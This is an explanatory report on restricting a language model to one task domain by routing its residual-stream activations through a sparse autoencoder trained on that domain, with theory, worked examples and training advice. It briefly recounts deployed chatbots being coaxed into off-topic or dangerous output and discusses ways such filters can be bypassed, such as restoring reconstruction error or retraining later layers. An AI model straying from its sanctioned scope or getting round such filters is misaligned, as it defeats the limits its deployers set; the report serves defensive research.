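# Using sparse autoencoders to constrain language model activations to a task domain

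## What it means to restrict a language model to one domain, and what a sparse autoencoder is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its developers train it on writing about nearly every subject. Companies usually build products on these models for much narrower purposes. A company that wants a biology tutor will probably take a general model and add written instructions to discuss only biology. The tutor can still write Python code or draft a tenancy agreement if a student words the request the right way, because the instructions do not remove anything the model learned in training. One proposal for narrowing the model itself is to insert into it a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much smaller neural network trained only on the internal activity that biology text produces. Everything the model has computed up to that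 point must then pass through the SAE, which can represent biology and ideally little else.

Deployed chatbots do stray outside their intended domains. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* recounts how, in January 2024, a customer of the British parcel firm DPD got the company's chatbot to write a poem criticising DPD and then to swear. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes how, between late 2025 and early 2026, users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to produce material unrelated to shopping, including, in one case, a list of places to get dangerous chemicals. Such anecdotes need some care, though, since according to the Fast Company article, the widely shared screenshots of a McDonald's bot debugging Python were probably fake.

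Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call the task of preventing such behaviour scoping. A scoped model must recognise whether a query belongs to the relevant domain, reject it if it does not, and answer it well if it does. In their notation, Q is the set of all queries, D_rel the relevant ones, D_irr all the others, R the set of valid responses and ⊥ a special symbol for rejection. Scoping is then a function f with

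f(q) ∈ R if q ∈ D_rel, and f(q) = ⊥ if q ∈ D_irr.

A model fails by this definition if it rejects everything or if its biology answers get worse. A biology tutor should also refuse almost everything that anyone could type, whereas in ordinary safety training the requests to refuse are few compared with the requests to answer.

### Listing what is allowed

Most safeguards specify what a model should not do. Developers collect examples of dangerous requests and train the model to refuse them, or they try to delete a particular body of knowledge. Hernandez argues in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, a 2025 MIT thesis, that this approach requires developers to anticipate every attack and every unwanted capability, which they cannot do. For example, the maker of the biology tutor could forbid code, legal advice and poetry but fail to anticipate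 questions about tax returns.

The alternative is to list what the model may do and withhold the rest by default. Computer security has used a version of this idea, called the principle of least privilege, since the 1970s. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as restricting the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to the minimum that their assigned tasks require. *The Model Hears You* (2025) gives the example of a PDF reader, which seldom needs the microphone or camera and so should have no access to either unless the user grants it.

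A list of permissions is appealing partly because its gaps are noticed sooner. If the list omits something legitimate, a user who is blocked soon complains. A gap in a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed for a long time, because ordinary users never try what it lets through.

Hernandez carries the principle over to AI as passive scoping: developers specify the knowledge and capabilities that a system should retain, and restrict all others by default. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, a group that included Hernandez, argue for much the same default in a post on the forum LessWrong. No universal agreement exists on the full list of unacceptable uses, they point out, so the purpose of the organisation that deploys a model should set the model's limits. (Their first trials happened to use biology text as the permitted domain.)

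Least privilege is harder to apply inside a language model than in a computer system, where a privilege is a well-defined action such as opening a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) can therefore make least privilege its first principle for autonomous AI agents and translate it directly into limits on file and network access. The inside of a language model has no such ready-made units, and *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) observes that one must decide what counts as a privilege in machine learning before asking which ones a task needs. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose defining privilege as the internal computation a model can reach while it processes a request. Lowering privilege then shrinks the set of functions the model can compute. A trained refusal is weaker, in their view,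 because the capability stays in the weights and another prompt may still bring it out. Their method acts on the weight matrices and an SAE filter acts on the vectors that flow between layers, but both aim to make the model incapable of tasks outside its domain, while most scoping methods aim to make it refuse them.

Excluding "everything else" is also difficult because a biology tutor needs some of it, including English grammar, the conventions of conversation and enough arithmetic to work out the ratios in a genetics problem. Yunis and colleagues note that narrow deployments still depend on general language understanding, and Delcourt and colleagues concede that some requests will not be clearly in-domain or out-of-domain. Any workable list of permissions has to include a good deal that is not biology, and some of that material also supports unwanted tasks.

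### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

Current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. As a transformer processes text, it holds a vector of numbers, often a few thousand long, for each token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, also reads from these vectors. The residual stream is therefore a natural place for a filter, because if the vectors of all tokens are replaced at one layer, the later layers can compute only from the replacements.

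Individual neurons (single positions in an activation) rarely respond to just one subject, which undermines the simpler plan of finding the neurons that handle code and setting them to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference because only a few features are present at any one token. Deleting a neuron therefore damages many features a little and may remove none of them.

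### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations. It takes an activation x with d numbers and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The output f has m entries, with m much larger than d, and each entry is a latent. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds a vector of the original size. Writing d_i for column i of W_dec makes the decoder easier to read:

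x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

Each latent has one learned direction d_i, and its value determines how much of that direction goes into the sum. The set of directions is the dictionary. The vector x̂ is the reconstruction, and the difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. For the word "mitosis" in a textbook sentence, the active latents might ideally include one for cell division, one for scientific definitions and a few for grammar, with nearly all the rest at zero.

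Training adjusts the SAE's own weights and leaves the language model alone. In the basic version it minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a chosen constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Without any sparsity rule, Shu and colleagues explain, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating it into meaningful parts.

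Researchers use three main sparsity rules:

- **L1 with ReLU** is the penalty just given. It has the side effect of pulling every active latent towards zero, so the SAE tends to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.
- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. The developer chooses k directly and needs no L1 penalty.
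- **JumpReLU** gives latents a learned threshold θ. In the notation of *LangFIR* (2026), JumpReLU(z) = z · 1[z > θ], which means that a value above the threshold passes unchanged and any other value becomes zero.

Suppose four latents have the values 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 2.4 before the rule applies. ReLU keeps all four, and only the penalty during training discourages the small ones. TopK with k = 2 keeps 3.1 and 2.4. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keeps everything except 0.2.

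The training loss has no term for subject matter, so what the dictionary learns depends on the text that supplied the activations. An SAE trained on activations from broad text is a general SAE, and one trained on activations from a single domain is a domain SAE. Interpretability researchers have their own reasons to want domain SAEs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which works with medical text, concludes that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Scoping depends on this, but it also requires that the dictionary reconstruct activations from other domains poorly. A complete medical dictionary could still reconstruct activations from tax law text quite well if the two domains share enough directions.

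### Measuring a reconstruction

Three figures come up in almost every study of SAEs. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. Some papers report the fraction that remains, under the name fraction of variance unexplained. For real values, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured a released general SAE at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On Wikipedia text about 38 of its roughly 16,000 latents were active per token, and the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.2255, so the SAE explained about 77% of the variance. Both means in the formula are averages of squares, which allows a small number of very large activations to dominate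 the result.

Variance explained also treats all directions alike, although later layers may depend heavily on a direction that carries little variance. Loss recovered addresses this by measuring the effect on the model's predictions. It uses the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, from three runs on the same text: one with the original activation (L_orig), one with the activation replaced by its reconstruction (L_SAE), and one with the activation replaced by zeros (L_zero).

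loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_orig)

If hypothetical losses on biology text are L_orig = 2.0, L_zero = 12.0 and L_SAE = 2.5, loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.5) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 95%. Even so, the 0.5 rise in loss (with natural logarithms) means that the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only about 61% of the probability it gave before. Loss recovered is high here because zeroing a whole layer's activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Some studies use the average activation instead of zeros, which gives a stricter baseline.

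Now suppose the same SAE gives L_SAE = 7.0 on Python code, with the other two losses unchanged. Loss recovered falls to 50%. This would be a defect in a general SAE, but it is the desired result when the goal is to restrict the model to biology. The quantity of interest is then the gap between the two percentages.

### Three ways to use an SAE in scoping

The most direct way to use an SAE is as a domain filter. The developer trains an SAE on the domain, inserts it in the model and passes x̂ to the later layers in place of x, discarding the reconstruction error. The developer doesn't have to specify what to remove, because the filter removes whatever the SAE cannot reconstruct. Hernandez proposes to implement passive scoping this way. In his tests, such filters were safer than prompting and a light form of fine-tuning, though they left room for improvement. A filter has no output corresponding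 to ⊥, so the tutor would still respond to a request for code, presumably with bad code. A filter alone therefore does not meet the definition of Yunis and colleagues, and the model would need a separate way to decline politely.

The insertion step does not depend on the domain. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) insert pretrained SAEs in the residual stream, without changing the model's weights, to study resistance to attacks. Their work is much more informative about the general effects of replacing activations than about restricting a model to one subject.

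A scope detector, by contrast, leaves the activations unchanged. It uses the latents to compute a score for each request, and the system rejects or reroutes requests whose scores suggest they are out of domain. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, build a detector from pretrained SAEs by recording which latents tend to follow one another across layers on in-domain text. They need no examples of out-of-domain requests, so their detector, like the filter, is based on what is allowed. However, if the detector wrongly admits a request, the model answers with its full ability.

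Developers can also edit chosen latents, for example by setting those that correspond to an unwanted subject to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* finds its latents by comparing the same harmful request with and without the wording of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), then shifts them while the model runs. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* amplifies latents associated with refusal, and reports lower benchmark scores even on safe inputs. Developers have to choose which latents to change, and everything else the SAE represents passes through. Switching off unwanted latents therefore requires a list of prohibitions, which passive scoping was meant to avoid.

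SAEs can also help specialise a model indirectly. *FineScope* (2025) uses one to select domain-relevant training examples, then specialises the model by pruning and fine-tuning it.

From here on, this report is mainly about the domain filter, which few studies have tested directly. Studies of detectors are relevant because they measure how much, if at all, the latents for in-domain and out-of-domain text differ. Studies that edit latents or insert general SAEs show roughly how much ordinary ability a model loses when an SAE changes its activations.

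## Theory: what reconstruction does to activations inside and outside the domain

A domain filter gives the later layers a vector that the SAE builds from its dictionary. How much this restricts the model depends on which vectors the dictionary can produce and which of them the encoder selects for text outside the domain. Most published theory concerns general SAEs and ordinary autoencoders. Results below with a named source are published, while the numerical examples and the applications to domain filters are inferences from the SAE equations.

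### What a filter can output

A filter's output is b_dec plus a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions. The weights are the latents, which are never negative, so the filter can add learned directions but not subtract them. The possible outputs therefore form a cone with its tip at b_dec. Sparsity narrows this set to a very large collection of thin cones, each spanned by k of the directions, where k is the maximum number of active latents.

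In-domain activations should lie close to this set if two common assumptions hold: an activation is approximately a sum of feature vectors with non-negative coefficients, and far fewer than d features are present at once. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) formalized these assumptions in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* and tested them on several families of small language models. They found the activations markedly sparser than control data such as Gaussian noise. This supports the premise of a filter, but it does not show that biology and tax law use different features.

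The filter restricts which directions appear together but not their size. It also treats familiar and unfamiliar combinations of up to k directions alike. A request for help growing a dangerous pathogen might consist entirely of features that also occur in biology textbooks, so a biology filter would let it through. Harmful requests within the domain therefore need a separate safeguard.

### Why this is only loosely a projection

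It is tempting to say that the filter projects each activation onto the domain. A projection moves a vector to the nearest point of some fixed set and leaves it alone if it is already there. Principal component analysis (PCA) provides a true projection. It finds the r perpendicular directions along which the domain's activations vary most. With these as the columns of a matrix V, and with the activations centred on zero, the reconstruction is

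x̂ = V Vᵀ x.

Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, applying the formula a second time changes nothing. If r is smaller than d, PCA also removes any part of an activation perpendicular to the r directions, whatever the input.

The guarantee does not extend to the inside of the subspace. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and fully trained linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from all the training data. In its simple ReLU example, the training points are all multiples of (1,1), and the autoencoder reconstructs c(1,1) perfectly even when c is enormous. The proofs do not transfer directly to SAEs, because the paper's networks have a narrow hidden layer and are used to detect anomalies in tables and images. The weakness in the ReLU example probably does transfer, since an SAE latent also responds linearly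 once it is active.

PCA projects the activation x itself, whereas a ReLU or TopK SAE projects the encoder's scores. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU moves the list of scores to the nearest list without negative entries, and TopK moves it to the nearest such list with at most k non-zero entries. Neither step guarantees that the decoded vector is the closest one to x that the dictionary could have produced.

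Finding the sparse combination of features closest to an activation is called sparse coding. Standard methods solve it through many rounds of adjustment for each input, but a sparse autoencoder's encoder gets a single pass. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives this pass as one step of such an iterative method, with extra learned parameters to reduce the error. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that one pass is not always enough. It considers N possible features, at most K of them present at a time (K ≥ 2), compressed into M numbers, where M is less than N but large enough for an ideal method to recover the features. An encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity must then fall short of the ideal on some inputs, because all N of its scores are linear functions of the same M numbers and cannot vary independently.

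One remedy is to keep the dictionary but replace the encoder with a search for the best latents for each activation. This would probably improve a filter's reconstruction of biology. It might also weaken the filter, because a thorough search would find good combinations of latents for out-of-domain activations too. An encoder trained only on biology might miss those combinations, and this may be part of how the filter restricts the model.

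Filtering an activation twice can also change it more than filtering it once. Suppose a latent has an encoder bias of −0.2 and no decoder bias, as might result from a penalty that pulls latents towards zero. An activation of length 3 along the latent's direction becomes 2.8 after one pass and 2.6 after two. Damage to in-domain activations is therefore likely to accumulate if a developer puts filters at several layers.

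Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe an SAE more exactly as a linear map plus a constant for as long as the same latents stay active. The rank of the map (the number of independent directions in its output) equals the number of active latents. When the set of active latents changes, a different map applies. A TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 38 could have up to about 10^115 of these maps, all sharing one dictionary. Budd and colleagues show that fitting a separate PCA in each region, meaning the activations that share a set of active latents, would be more accurate, but the latents would then mean something different in every region. They also note that TopK and JumpReLU outputs jump at the boundaries between regions. A slight rewording of a request could, in principle, push an activation across a boundary and noticeably change what the reconstruction preserves.

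### A worked example

In a simple example, each of a model's activations is a vector of three numbers, and the domain SAE has learned two directions, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). The SAE has no biases, and its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies ReLU.

The filter should preserve most of an in-domain activation and remove most of an out-of-domain one. An in-domain activation of (2, 1, 0.1) gives latents of 2 and 1, so the reconstruction is (2, 1, 0). The error, (0, 0, 0.1), has a squared length of 0.01, which is 0.2% of the original's 5.01. An out-of-domain activation of (0.5, 0, 3) gives latents of 0.5 and 0, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 0, 0). This loses 9 of the original squared length of 9.25, or 97%.

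If training adds the direction (0,0,1) to the dictionary, the out-of-domain activation passes through unchanged. In-domain reconstruction also becomes perfect, so a developer who checked only biology text would consider the new SAE an improvement.

Suppose instead that the third direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and that the SAE keeps only its strongest latent. The scores for (0.5, 0, 3) are 0.5, 0 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The SAE therefore keeps the third latent and outputs 2.2 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (1.76, 0, 1.32).

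| Dictionary | Output for (0.5, 0, 3) | Squared length of the error, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 97% |
| The same, plus (0,0,1) | (0.5, 0, 3) | 0% |
| The first two, plus (0.8,0,0.6), strongest latent only | (1.76, 0, 1.32) | 48% |

If (0.8, 0, 0.6) represents a biology concept, the SAE has turned mostly out-of-domain content into a strong signal for that concept. The component along the first axis has more than tripled, from 0.5 to 1.76, yet the error is only about half that in the first row. A moderate reconstruction error alone therefore does not show whether some of the out-of-domain content survived or the filter replaced it with something else.

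Keeping only one latent also makes reconstruction worse inside the domain. With this dictionary, (2, 1, 0.1) becomes (2, 0, 0) and loses 20% of its squared length, whereas it lost almost none with the original two-direction SAE.

### Four fates of an out-of-domain input

The example shows an out-of-domain activation being erased, passed through or rewritten. It can also degrade into noise, though illustrating this takes more dimensions. An activation from Python code might overlap slightly with dozens of unrelated biology directions. The SAE would then activate several of them weakly, and their sum would resemble neither a code activation nor any biology activation that the later layers received in training.

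Each outcome should affect the model's behaviour differently. If the filter passes the content, the model keeps the unwanted ability. If the filter erases it, the model continues as though that part of the request were missing. If the filter rewrites it, the model might fluently answer a biology question that the user didn't ask. If the filter turns it into noise, the model will more likely produce incoherent text. One request can have several of these outcomes at once, since the filter may pass its grammar but erase its programming terms.

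Erasing the out-of-domain part of an activation can leave a faint trace of biology as nearly everything the later layers receive. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before most of their computations, so the later layers would treat (0.5, 0, 0) much like (5, 0, 0). The decoder bias reduces this effect when it is large compared with the trace, but it then adds a typical biology activation.

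*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) contains real examples of rewriting and of something close to noise. A steering vector is a difference between average activations, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi passed a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, through a general SAE at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The strongest latent had a value of 95.04, compared with 89.06 when the input was a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest latents were the same for both inputs. Most of the output came from the encoder's biases, which compensate for components that ordinary activations always contain and steering vectors lack.

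The same steering vector had a negative component along the direction of latent 14004. SAE latents cannot have negative activations, so latent 14004 stayed at zero. Latent 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82), became active, even though it rarely activated on any of the prompts used to make the steering vector.

This is good evidence that an SAE can misrepresent a vector unlike its training data, but it probably overstates the problem for a domain filter. Activations from tax law text are real activations, with the usual length and shared components, so the biases of a biology SAE should fit them fairly well.

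### What determines the outcome

Dictionary width matters because a wide dictionary doesn't have to delete any direction. If any number of latents can be active, non-negative combinations of d + 1 well-chosen directions can produce every vector in a d-dimensional space. In three dimensions, (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (−1,−1,−1) are enough. An SAE usually has several times as many directions as dimensions, so its dictionary can probably express any activation, whether or not it relates to biology. A wide filter therefore excludes activations only through sparsity and the encoder's training.

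An SAE can reconstruct part of its input activations even when its decoder directions are random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions are frozen at their random initial values. The frozen versions explained between 27% and 43% of the variance in three of four configurations and none in the fourth. SAEs with a looser version of this restriction explained about 70%. The encoders in these tests were trained on the relevant activations, whereas a biology SAE's encoder would not have been trained on code. Even so, a biology SAE does not need features for code to reconstruct part of the activations on code.

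A developer could regain the guarantee that PCA offers by choosing fewer directions than dimensions. This would probably reduce in-domain quality, because superposition means that the domain itself may use more features than there are dimensions.

A low L0 restricts the output more directly. With 20 active latents, the reconstruction has at most 20 adjustable coefficients, however many directions the dictionary holds. That can be enough for biology activations if training has found directions that suit them, while activations from other domains should fit less well. If L0 is too low, the filter begins to discard in-domain content too, as in the worked example. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction errors of general SAEs and found that a linear function of the original activation could predict between 15% and 72%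 of the variation in the error vector. The share fell as width and L0 rose. They infer that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces. A domain filter works well if out-of-domain content lies in subspaces that its SAE mostly fails to learn.

The sparsity rule also affects what is likely to happen to out-of-domain content. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has what Hindupur and colleagues call a half-space receptive field, meaning that it is active for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore respond to tax law if the activation falls on that side, but if no latent reaches its threshold, the reconstruction is just b_dec. TopK keeps the k highest positive scores, even when all of them are weak. ReLU and JumpReLU should therefore erase more out-of-domain content, while TopK should rewrite more of it or turn it into noise.

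Some latents are active so often that sparsity hardly limits them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) study dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these were a by-product of training, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, but removing an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The dense signals therefore seem to be in the model's activations, and a domain SAE will probably learn them too.

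Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A single latent can only add a positive multiple of its direction, but a filter that contains both latents in a pair can pass any amount along that line, positive or negative. For that part of the activation, the filter behaves like PCA.

Many of the signals are fairly harmless. Sun and colleagues identify dense latents that track a token's position in the sentence, its part of speech, or how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others may carry subject matter. In one pair at layer 12, one latent appeared to track casino facts and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two appeared to track healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent or the other while the model wrote a continuation, and had a language model judge which concept the continuation matched. The judge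 rated 4.3% of cases unclear when given examples of the latents' activity from the same text, and 71.1% when given examples from other texts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may work as a register, whose content depends on the text, although they have not ruled out a general meaning that is hard to interpret. If they are right, a biology SAE would learn the register because it is active on biology text. The same register could hold a distinction that matters to a legal question, and a filter built from the SAE could then preserve that distinction.

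Less frequent features, such as those for the arithmetic that a biology tutor needs, can also be shared with unwanted tasks. The model is most likely to retain the ability to do unwanted tasks that need only these general features, and to lose it for those that depend on specialised features absent from the domain text.

### Adding the error back, and routes around the filter

Interpretability researchers who edit latents often add the reconstruction error back afterwards, so that the SAE's inaccuracies do not disturb the rest of the model. But adding the error restores the original activation:

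x̂ + (x − x̂) = x.

Adding the reconstruction error back stops the SAE from working as a filter, because it restores the content that the filter was supposed to remove. In the first version of the worked example, that content was the error (0, 0, 3). If the developer also changes some latents, the model receives x plus those changes, which still includes everything the SAE could not represent.

Partly correcting the reconstruction error carries the same risk. Since much of the error is linearly predictable from x, a developer could add a learned linear correction to recover some of the lost accuracy on biology. But the correction would apply to every input, so it may also restore out-of-domain content. It needs testing on both biology and out-of-domain text.

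The SAE's reconstruction should replace the full residual stream. If it replaces only what one layer adds to the stream, the rest of the stream still carries the original information to later layers.

The filter must also cover every token from the start of the prompt. If a developer filters only the tokens that the model generates, attention in the later layers can still copy information into the filtered positions from the prompt's unfiltered vectors, which describe the user's request in full. Switching the filter on after the model has processed the prompt causes the same problem, because models store intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them.

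When the filter covers the whole stream at one layer, there is no direct route around it, but the later layers keep all their weights. A filter near the start of the model acts before most of the computation has happened. If it passes enough information to identify the words of a request, the later layers may still be able to compute the answer. A filter near the end acts after the model has computed most of its answer, so it needs to block the answer itself. Each token the model writes also becomes input for the next step, so a small leak at every token could add up over a long response.

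### A limit on least-privilege representations

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* proves that useful representations must reveal more than their task requires. In the paper's privacy setting, a user wants to send a service provider a representation Z of an input X, such as a photograph, so that the provider can infer a task label Y, such as whether the person is smiling. The provider should learn nothing else about the photograph.

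The definition allows for what the label itself gives away. Let S be any other attribute of the input. A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every possible S,

Pr[correct guess of S from Z and Y] / Pr[correct guess of S from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ,

where the guesser uses the best possible strategy. One measure of usefulness has a similar form:

utility = log₂(accuracy on Y using Z / accuracy of always guessing the most common label).

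The theorem assumes that inputs and labels come from finite sets and that every label has a nonzero probability for every input, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. Under these assumptions, no representation can satisfy the principle with parameter γ and have utility greater than γ. The result holds for any way of producing the representation, and it still holds when utility is measured by mutual information.

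For instance, if always guessing the most common label is right 50% of the time and using the representation raises this to 90%, utility is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85. The provider must then be able to guess some attribute about 1.8 times as accurately with the representation as with the label alone. In experiments on face photographs, every task the researchers tried had at least one attribute whose leakage exceeded the representation's utility. When they trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, a different attribute became the one that leaked most.

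The proof covers any representation, including the output of a domain filter. Whether its assumptions fit depends on how the task is defined. If X is biology text and Y is the next token, they fit reasonably well, since almost any token has a small chance of coming next. A filter whose output helps predict the next token must then reveal something else about the text. But this could be something harmless, such as the passage's style, which would not imply that the model can still write Python.

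The assumptions fit scoping less well. Let X cover all possible requests, and let Y be a valid answer for biology requests and the rejection symbol ⊥ for all others, as Yunis and colleagues define it. For a clear request for Python code, ⊥ has probability 1 and every other label has probability 0. This violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem does not rule out an ideal filter that sends every out-of-domain request to the same vector and leaves biology intact. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* notes that a better trade-off may be possible when the assumption does not hold, and proves that a representation with no excess leakage exists whenever the input fully determines the label.

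The theorem also assumes a guesser that can use any information in Z, which the layers after a filter normally cannot do. Those layers are frozen and can only apply the computations they learned in their original training, so traces of a legal question might survive in x̂ in a form they cannot use. But an attacker who can retrain the layers comes much closer to the theorem's guesser, because training could adapt them to whatever information the filter still lets through.

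## How a domain autoencoder is trained

A domain SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from text in the domain. A filter must also reconstruct activations from other text poorly, but training does not optimize for this because the training data contains no such text. The developer can influence reconstruction outside the domain only indirectly, through the choice of training text, the number of latents, how many are active at once, and the initial weights. Most published advice on these choices comes from interpretability research, where there is little reason to avoid a dictionary that covers too much, so some of it needs changing for a filter.

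### The procedure from text to filter

The developer first collects and cleans domain text. Biology papers can contain Python scripts, licence terms and budget tables, and an SAE trained on them may learn directions for all three. The format of the text also matters. A model used as a biology tutor has to hold conversations and refuse some requests, and textbooks contain no examples of either. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites an earlier finding that SAEs trained on chat data captured a latent for refusal, while SAEs trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, did not. Filtering activations through an SAE trained only on textbooks might therefore weaken the model's ability to refuse dangerous biology questions. Adding sample tutoring conversations, including some refusals, would probably help.

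Some of the text must be kept out of training. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) uses separate parts of a web corpus to choose settings, measure the finished SAE, and test the language model with the SAE inserted. The developer of a filter also needs out-of-domain text for measurement. If the developer uses tax law and Python to choose the settings, the final test should use other subjects, because the filter might otherwise look more general than it is.

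The developer next chooses a layer. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) uses the residual stream after the 24th block of Qwen-2.5-7B, which it describes as a mid-to-late layer, and Chen and colleagues mostly use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Neither group chose its layer with filtering in mind, so the developer would have to try several. Damage to the model accumulates when SAEs are inserted at several layers. When Chen and colleagues inserted general SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 3.55 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven.

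The developer then runs the language model on the domain text and records the residual stream at the chosen layer for every token. Including every position matters more for a filter than for interpretation, because the filter has to process every token in use. If the training data leaves out certain tokens, such as the first one in each text, the SAE may reconstruct them badly.

Activations vary in scale from model to model and layer to layer, so training usually works on normalised values. Deshpande computes an average activation μ and a single scale s from a calibration sample, and keeps both fixed from then on:

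x_norm = (x − μ) / s

An inserted SAE must reverse this step by multiplying its output by s and adding μ. In a biology filter, μ is the average biology activation, so every output contains it regardless of the input.

The two main settings are the width (the number of latents) and L0. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, Deshpande uses 16,384 latents with a target L0 of 32. Deshpande enforces sparsity with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than 32 and others fewer. After training, developers usually replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold. This is a disadvantage in a filter because a fixed threshold doesn't limit how many latents an unfamiliar input can activate.

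The amount of training text varies widely. Deshpande trains each main SAE on about 100 million tokens, Koriagin and colleagues use a billion per domain, and Chen and colleagues train SAEs on 2 or 4 billion tokens of general text. A narrow domain may not have that much. Textbooks on one school or college subject contain perhaps 1 to 10 million tokens, and repeated passes over so little text could make the SAE overfit to those books.

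Some latents go dead during training, meaning they stop activating on any of the text. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses an extra loss term to revive them. For BatchTopK, this term trains the strongest dead latents to reconstruct the current reconstruction error. For JumpReLU, it is a small penalty that pushes the dead latents' scores up towards the threshold.

Dead latents are usually considered wasted capacity, but in a filter they may also let out-of-domain information through. A latent that never activates on biology text could still activate on code and add its direction to the output. After training, the developer can run the SAE on a large held-out sample of biology text and delete every latent that never activates. This doesn't change the reconstruction of that sample, and it prevents the filter from using those latents to reconstruct other inputs.

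Finally, the developer inserts the SAE in the frozen language model and measures the loss on held-out domain text. A more sensitive measure compares the model's whole prediction with and without the filter. If p(t) is the original probability of next token t and q(t) is the probability with the filter in place, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = sum over all t of p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t)),

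which is zero only when the two predictions agree exactly. The same measurement on out-of-domain text shows whether the filter restricts anything.

### Starting from scratch, from a general SAE or from its errors

A developer who already has a general SAE can fine-tune it on domain text instead of training a new one from random weights. They can also leave the general SAE unchanged and train a small second SAE on its reconstruction errors for domain text. The second SAE doesn't have to use latents for grammar and other common features, because the general SAE already covers them.

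These options perform similarly inside the domain. A stricter version of loss recovered compares them by replacing L_zero with the loss under the general SAE. It measures how much of the gap between the general SAE's loss and the original loss is closed by the new SAE, as a fraction.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2B, with textbooks as the domain text, fine-tuning the general SAE and training a new one from scratch both close slightly more of the gap than training on the errors. The SAE trained from scratch has only an eighth as many latents as the fine-tuned one. This is encouraging for a filter because it suggests that a fairly small SAE can serve the domain about as well as a large one that began with general features. However, the evidence covers only one model and a few school and college subjects.

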